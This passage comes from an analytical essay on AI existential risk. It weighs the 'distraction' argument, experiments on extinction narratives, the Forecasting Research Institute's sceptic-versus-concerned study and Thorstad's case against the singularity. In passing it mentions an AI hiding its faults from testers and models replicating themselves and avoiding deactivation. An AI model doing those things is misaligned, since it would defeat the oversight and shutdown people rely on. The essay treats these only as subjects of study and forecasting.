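2. Those systems perform narrow tasks and have little to do with AGI.
3. Worry about superintelligence takes attention away from the harm they do.
4. So people should deal with the present harm and stop worrying about superintelligence.

Step 1 contradicts the low-present-risk claim. Step 2 is close to the not-soon claim, but Acemoglu gave no date or probability. Step 3 is the bridge premise, and he came closest to stating it when he complained that alarm about AI focuses too much on the distant future. Even with step 3, the conclusion doesn't follow, because worry about superintelligence could take some attention away from present problems and still be worthwhile, depending on how likely superintelligence is and how bad it would be.

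### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had analysed the 2016 survey, replied later that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He read Acemoglu as arguing that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. He compared this to saying that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires.

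That reading is a little unfair, because Acemoglu never said future AI would be safe. But the comparison still counts against his advice, because a hurricane today is not a reason to stop worrying about a future famine.

Alexander also checked the evidence on jobs. In the paper behind the 1% figure, Acemoglu and his co-authors reported that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but they found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander accepted that the surveillance of the Uyghurs was real and extremely bad, which is enough to reject the low-present-risk claim on most readings of "serious". But he noted that electricity helps police states too, and a superintelligence would differ from both electricity and surveillance AI because it would be a new kind of actor, with ethics that people only partly control. This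 is a reason to study superintelligence separately, but it doesn't make superintelligence any more likely to arrive.

Eugene Norman, a reader, objected to the climate comparison. He wrote that climate change now and worse climate change later are the same process, whereas narrow AI would not lead to superintelligence because nothing in the algorithms could become self-aware. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that programs without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go. He agreed that a formula for deciding parole would never become superintelligent. He was worried about learning algorithms, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had mastered Go and then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. He expected their successors to learn an ever wider range of skills, though he thought problems with motivation and attention might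 stall progress.

Norman was right about the limits of the comparison. Today's wildfires are evidence of worse fires to come because the same warming drives both, but a biased parole formula is no evidence that superintelligence is coming. Alexander showed that present harm is no reason to dismiss later harm, but gave only a rough argument that the later harm might come.

Norman's objection doesn't support Acemoglu's argument, though, because it doesn't depend on present harms. If narrow AI can't lead to superintelligence, that is a reason not to fear superintelligence whether or not today's AI does any harm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) also addresses future risk directly, by examining each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

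Acemoglu has since changed his description of what AI can do. In 2021 he wrote that it was not even very good at understanding language. He told Fortune (2026) that only someone with their head in the sand could still think AI was a "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings words together without understanding them. This weakens step 2. It also complicates his original worry that AI was good enough to replace workers but not good enough to raise productivity and so create demand for labour elsewhere.

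### Three versions of the distraction argument

Step 3 is a form of what critics and defenders call the distraction argument. People who make it may mean that attention is limited, that talk of the far future serves companies' interests, or that speculative risks deserve less weight.

Alexander considered the version of the argument based on limited attention in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. Worry about police brutality probably increases worry about police faking evidence, since both make people trust the police less. Economists would call these worries complements, as opposed to substitutes, where more of one means less of the other. Alexander struggled to think of any two causes that people sincerely treated as substitutes, and he doubted that present and future AI risks were the exception. He added that the money for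 long-term AI safety came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, who would otherwise spend it on preventing pandemics or nuclear war rather than on algorithmic bias.

The point about money holds only for private donors. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in Noema magazine in 2023, pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every risk. If a parliament has time for only one AI bill, a bill on superintelligence takes the place of one on facial recognition, whoever pays for the research.

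A 2023 editorial in Nature made the claim about companies. It said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this and similar criticisms into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

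- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained this better than warnings about extinction did. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes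 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accepted that some trade-offs may be real. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data might reduce present harms without helping to prevent extinction. Newsom's record shows that a politician can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more he or anyone else would have done without that talk. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so readers who distrust such campaigns may want a second opinion.

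If warnings of extinction help companies, that is a reason to check what the companies say and to be wary of the rules they propose, but it doesn't make the warnings false.

To illustrate the view that speculative risks deserve less weight, one commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared worrying about AI risk to researching how to treat trauma in people who wake from cryogenic sleep when soldiers need treatment for trauma now. Richards and colleagues compared worrying about AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. They thought this reasoning was a poor guide to priorities because an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero.

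In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the opposite rule: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He does not think the comparison with Pascal applies to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The median in the 2024 survey was 10%, though many respondents may have been guessing. Price's rule helps to decide which risks deserve serious study, but how much to spend on each also depends on whether the spending would do any good.

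### Experiments on whether warnings of extinction distract people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the limited-attention argument. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

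Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

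The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
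| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of those increases was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry more about the other.

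The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one. But half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third can't rule out an effect specific to Britain.

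Their title says flatly that the narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The experiments support her wording better, since a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there is no effect.

They also can't show what happens to budgets and legislation. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a finance ministry that funds one programme has less money for another. The participants were members of the public who read a few headlines, while critics are mainly worried about regulators, editors and funders who hear the same warnings for years. To test for effects on policy, researchers would have to compare spending, committee time and bills before and after warnings of extinction became common, and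 estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

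The distraction argument depends on the assumption that present and future risks are separate. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four dimensions, each a matter of degree. The last two columns of the table below apply these dimensions to Acemoglu's examples and to the scenario he wanted people to stop worrying about.

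| Dimension | What it measures | Acemoglu's examples | An uncontrolled superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI is | Systems in use in 2021 | Far more advanced systems |
| Impacts | When the effects occur | Already, though some may last for generations | At an unknown date |
| Certainty | How well people understand the problem | Partly documented | Speculative |
| Extremity | How large the harm is | Large, but short of extinction | Possibly extinction |

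The labels "near-term" and "long-term" leave out some combinations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about the long-term effects of current systems. Biased algorithms could entrench inequality irreversibly, and applications that need large amounts of data could permanently change people's expectations of privacy. Someone who calls these problems "near-term" because the technology exists today may overlook how long they could last.

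In their view, the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom was mostly about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further in examining the long-term effects of ordinary AI. She defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

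Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

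This catastrophe does not require a singularity, so it could happen even if an intelligence explosion is impossible. It is less clear whether it requires transformative AI. The loss of 40% of jobs falls short of Karnofsky's threshold, which is most of the world's jobs. But the AI of 2040 in her scenario also maintains and improves itself, and its effects might well be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The scenario therefore belongs under either P(H|not A) or P(H|A, not E) in the formula for P(H) above.

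Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible, because economies and supply chains did recover. She gives no probability for her scenario and says researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

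If she is right, the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. She recommends centralised control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She recommends a network of bodies for accumulative risks, each monitoring one sector and sharing its findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Work on the harms Acemoglu describes would then also be work on existential risk. That supports his view that governments should act on those harms now, but it gives no reason to ignore superintelligence.

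### The strongest case for putting present harms first

Richards and colleagues defend a more modest conclusion than Acemoglu's. They accept that some research on existential risk should continue, and deny only that extinction by a superintelligence deserves the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare this risk to an asteroid strike, a real existential risk on which governments spend relatively little because they consider it improbable. They also expect people to have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence could threaten them. Swoboda and colleagues think this underestimates what a superintelligence could do.

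Their case rests partly on limited attention, but also on the possibility that some measures against future risks could make present problems worse. Limits on the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. But work on present harms may also help with later ones. For example, research on detecting manipulation by today's systems could be useful against more capable systems. Alexander's readers made a similar point, and he largely agreed, but he thought some future problems needed work before they appeared. A system that hides its faults from the people testing it is easier to study in a laboratory than after someone has given it control of weapons.

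The case is strongest when it compares what extra effort would achieve rather than the sizes of the two risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme against present harms would save 10,000 lives, and that the same money spent on reducing the risk from superintelligence would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second programme would save 8,000 lives on average. The first would do more good, even if the overall chance of extinction were 10%.

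If the money could cut the chance of extinction by two in a million, it would save 16,000 lives on average and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can measure changes that small, which is a reason to prefer programmes whose results people can check. But the calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will favour the second programme even if it reduces the risk by much less.

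## The 2023 study that brought sceptics and worried experts together

The calculation above took the chance of human extinction as given. People who have studied that chance disagree about it by a factor of more than a hundred, and in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out why. The results suggest that most of the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts isn't about when advanced AI will arrive, which is the subject of the not-soon claim.

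The institute already had evidence of the disagreement. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, usually no more than two years ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

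Scott Alexander suggested one reason in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The 2023 study gave a smaller group more time to work on a single disagreement.

### The participants and their forecasts

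The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

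The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that their disagreement depended on.

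An existential catastrophe meant one of three things:

- human extinction;
- a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years;
- a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the human population below one million for at least a million years.

This is a very demanding definition. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not meet it if the survivors eventually recovered.

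| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a year, before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
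| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so even the small convergence may have had little to do with the study.

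A survey at the end of the study counted against Alexander's explanation, because each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Both groups reported, for instance, that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

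The size of the gap is partly a result of how the institute chose people. It looked for people with forecasts below 1% or above 10%, so the median respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at 5%, would probably have qualified for neither group. The groups' figures of 0.12% and 20% are therefore poor estimates of what superforecasters or AI experts think in general.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. They also recommended reading on AI risk for the sceptics, who were asked to start with a series of essays by Karnofsky. If this one-sided preparation had shaped the forecasts, the sceptics should have become more worried, but they hardly did. Recruitment is a bigger problem for the concerned group, because people from one funder's network may share assumptions. Concerned researchers from elsewhere might have given different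 reasons for their fears.

### Why "long timelines" is the wrong description

The sceptics and the worried experts both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, which is close to AGI in the broad sense. Describing one group as having long timelines and the other as having short ones would therefore be misleading.

A rough calculation shows how little of the gap this forecast can explain. Let A be the arrival of such AI by 2100 and H an existential catastrophe caused by AI by then, and suppose that only AI this capable could cause one. Then P(H|A) = P(H) / P(A), which gives:

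- sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 = about 0.13%;
- concerned participants: 20% / 0.88 = about 23%.

If the sceptics became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people, but no plausible correction would remove a difference this large.

Timing still matters, because the 90% forecasts cover arrival at any time this century, and AI that arrived in 2095 would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline. The groups also disagreed sharply about whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. That question is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI because it concerns effects, and the median sceptic put the chance at only 2%. Many sceptics therefore accepted something like the not-soon claim about AI's effects, while expecting its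 abilities to exceed most of ours within the century.

The dates of 2450 and 2045 show the same difference. Participants named the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The sceptics expected AI to gain this power centuries after it became better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. The institute listed the length of this delay among the questions needing more research.

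Four expectations drove much of the disagreement about risk, according to Rosenberg and colleagues:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond humans in all relevant domains;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

Only the expectation about AI getting far beyond humans concerns timelines, and even that is more about superintelligence than AGI. Describing the sceptics as people with long timelines suggests that faster progress towards AGI would win them over. It might persuade some, but the others would still want to know why such AI would kill everyone.

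The date of 2450 is not a forecast of disaster either. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. The institute noted that participants would not necessarily regard displacement as bad.

Disagreement about an intelligence explosion doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, though the evidence is weaker. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. They tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. The median sceptic gave it a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 15%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe would be 0.30% and the concerned group's 32%,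 so they would still differ by a factor of about a hundred. But a single leap in efficiency is much less than an intelligence explosion, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the question.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Over a thousand years, the forecasts were much closer, at 30% and 40%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time.

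But besides extinction, this question also covered AI halving the human population and AI reducing average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The 30% therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.12% to show that the sceptics think extinction is merely delayed. Including a wider range of harms doesn't bring the groups together by itself, at least for mass death, since the sceptics still put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2100 at 1%, while the worried experts put it at 32%.

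Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarming. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Anyone who cites the sceptics to show that governments can ignore AI risk must also assume that a risk of around 1% is small enough to ignore, which at least some of the sceptics rejected.

### How the study measured a good crux

In the study, a crux was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and the institute suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most to be answered by 2030. A dramatic event makes a poor crux if it is very unlikely, because the forecaster will probably learn nothing from waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore combined the size of each possible change in the estimate with its probability.

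Their example is a concerned participant who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%. Let C be a "yes" answer to the crux question, which the participant thinks has a 20% chance. A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates must average out at the original one:

P(H) = P(C) P(H|C) + P(not C) P(H|not C) = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

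Anyone who expected to end up lower on average should have lowered the estimate already. What the participant can expect is less uncertainty. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

S(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. This formula reproduces the study's published values once they are expressed as percentages of the maximum.

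| Situation | Probability of the situation | Estimate of catastrophe | Uncertainty S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 |
| "Yes" | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| "No" | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |
| Average after the answer | | 25% | 0.769 |

Uncertainty falls by 0.042 on average, about 5% of the original 0.811, so the question is about 5% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. For the sceptics, the figure was nearly 10%, though they had much less uncertainty to begin with.

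For both groups, the most informative question was about their own peers' future views. The concerned group's question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would give extinction at least a 5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new information, although deference to friends and colleagues could have the same effect.

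A question can be informative for one person without reducing disagreement between two. To measure the reduction in disagreement, the institute compared the expected gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant before and after the answer. By this measure, the best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

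The table shows the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom the report gives the aliases Blake and Yael.

| Situation | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| "Yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| "No" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combined into about 22%. Weighting the two later gaps by that probability gives an average of 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure is apparently lower because they scored disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best question they found would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point.

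Even that point depends on a "no". A "yes" would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Sceptics who start this low cannot consistently expect large changes. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

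Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and some noted that 4% growth would not be very unusual for the United States.

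Each group had 11 people, so recruiting one or two different people could have changed a median, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that chance could account for much of the ranking of questions. They also asked about each event separately, and several surprising events together might close far more than 5% of the gap by 2030.

The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and would give more weight to a demonstration of dangerous behaviour than to another argument.

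### How the tournament's first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether either side had been better at predicting AI. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

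| What happened in AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
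| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their median forecast for the olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, while the experts' was 2030. These errors are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' more cautious forecasts of AI capabilities. But there are only four outcomes, and they are not independent tests because they all come from the same period of rapid progress in language models.

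The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate in other fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They may have been closer on AI partly because they expected faster change in general, and AI was the field that did change fast.

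Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters' past success is therefore weak support for their low estimates of extinction risk, and their failure to foresee the olympiad result is weak evidence against those estimates. Both arguments assume that forecasting skill over three years carries over to a forecast for 2100. The results don't support that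 assumption, but they don't rule it out either, especially as the questions covered hydrogen prices as well as AI.

Karger and colleagues also suggest that views may have failed to converge because people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. This fits the finding that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. It doesn't show that the extreme forecasts are mistaken, and sceptics making forecasts for 2100 face just as little risk of events proving them wrong.

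The next large set of forecasting questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute has left open how much accurate forecasts about AI in 2030 should increase trust in a forecast of catastrophe by 2100.

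## Thorstad's argument against the singularity, and what follows if it is right

Participants in the 2023 study spent only about ten minutes on whether AI might start to improve itself rapidly. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave a whole paper to a stronger version of that question. The hypothesis he attacks has three parts:

- artificial agents improve themselves, and their general intelligence grows as a result;
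- the growth accelerates, and keeps accelerating for a long time;
- it continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He objects only to the growth that supporters of the singularity hypothesis expect afterwards, so his paper doesn't support the not-soon claim. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, but his paper doesn't go as far as the no-singularity claim, because he argues that the hypothesis is improbable on present evidence, not that it is physically impossible.

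Exponential growth would not be enough for a singularity of this kind. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which extrapolated the growth of the time to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

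### Five reasons to doubt sustained acceleration

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is the burden of proof. He argues that a claim this unusual starts with a low probability, so its supporters need strong evidence, not just a story in which it comes true. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. The answer depends partly on his other four reasons, which explain why he sets the starting probability so low.

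Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. Progress in computer chips has also become harder. Moore's law is the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, and the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI researchers might remember more and learn faster than human ones, but they too would be left with the ideas that are harder to find.

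A small decline in returns has a large effect when it compounds. If each generation of AI were 10% better than the last, the hundredth would be nearly 14,000 times as capable as the original. If the gain instead shrank by a tenth with each generation, from 10% to 9% to 8.1%, capability would never reach three times its starting level.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. For AI, the slow tenth might be building factories or generating electricity. One of Harris's readers replied that developers can often get round a shortage, for example by using more computing power when they run out of data. That makes a complete halt less likely, but there may not be a substitute for every scarce input. Even a tenfold speedup would be large, since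 a year's worth of AI research would take about five weeks.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, packing them more tightly creates heat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Such limits guarantee that growth will slow eventually, but it could slow just above human ability or far beyond it.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

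This reason depends heavily on the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Neither the rating nor the ratio is obviously the right measure of intelligence, which is a problem both for Thorstad's linear trends and for anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

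### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for a singularity

David Chalmers's three-step argument, described earlier, requires each generation of AI to be good enough at design to produce a comparable improvement in the next. He defends this with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

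Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that intelligence and design ability are different. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are convincing, but they only remove one argument for the thesis, which could still be true.

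Bostrom gives more detail, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the design effort going into AI, weighted by quality, by the difficulty of making it more intelligent:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom offers five reasons to expect it to stay low. Thorstad thinks three of them describe plausible improvements that wouldn't lead to an explosion: tidying up a computer emulation of a human brain, giving AI more to read, and running it on better hardware. For example, an AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has it and hasn't become superintelligent. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight could produce superintelligence, and that AI could pass a threshold of general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad regards these as restatements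 of the singularity hypothesis.

Bostrom's faster model also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. To support this, he supposes that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence.

### The growth equation

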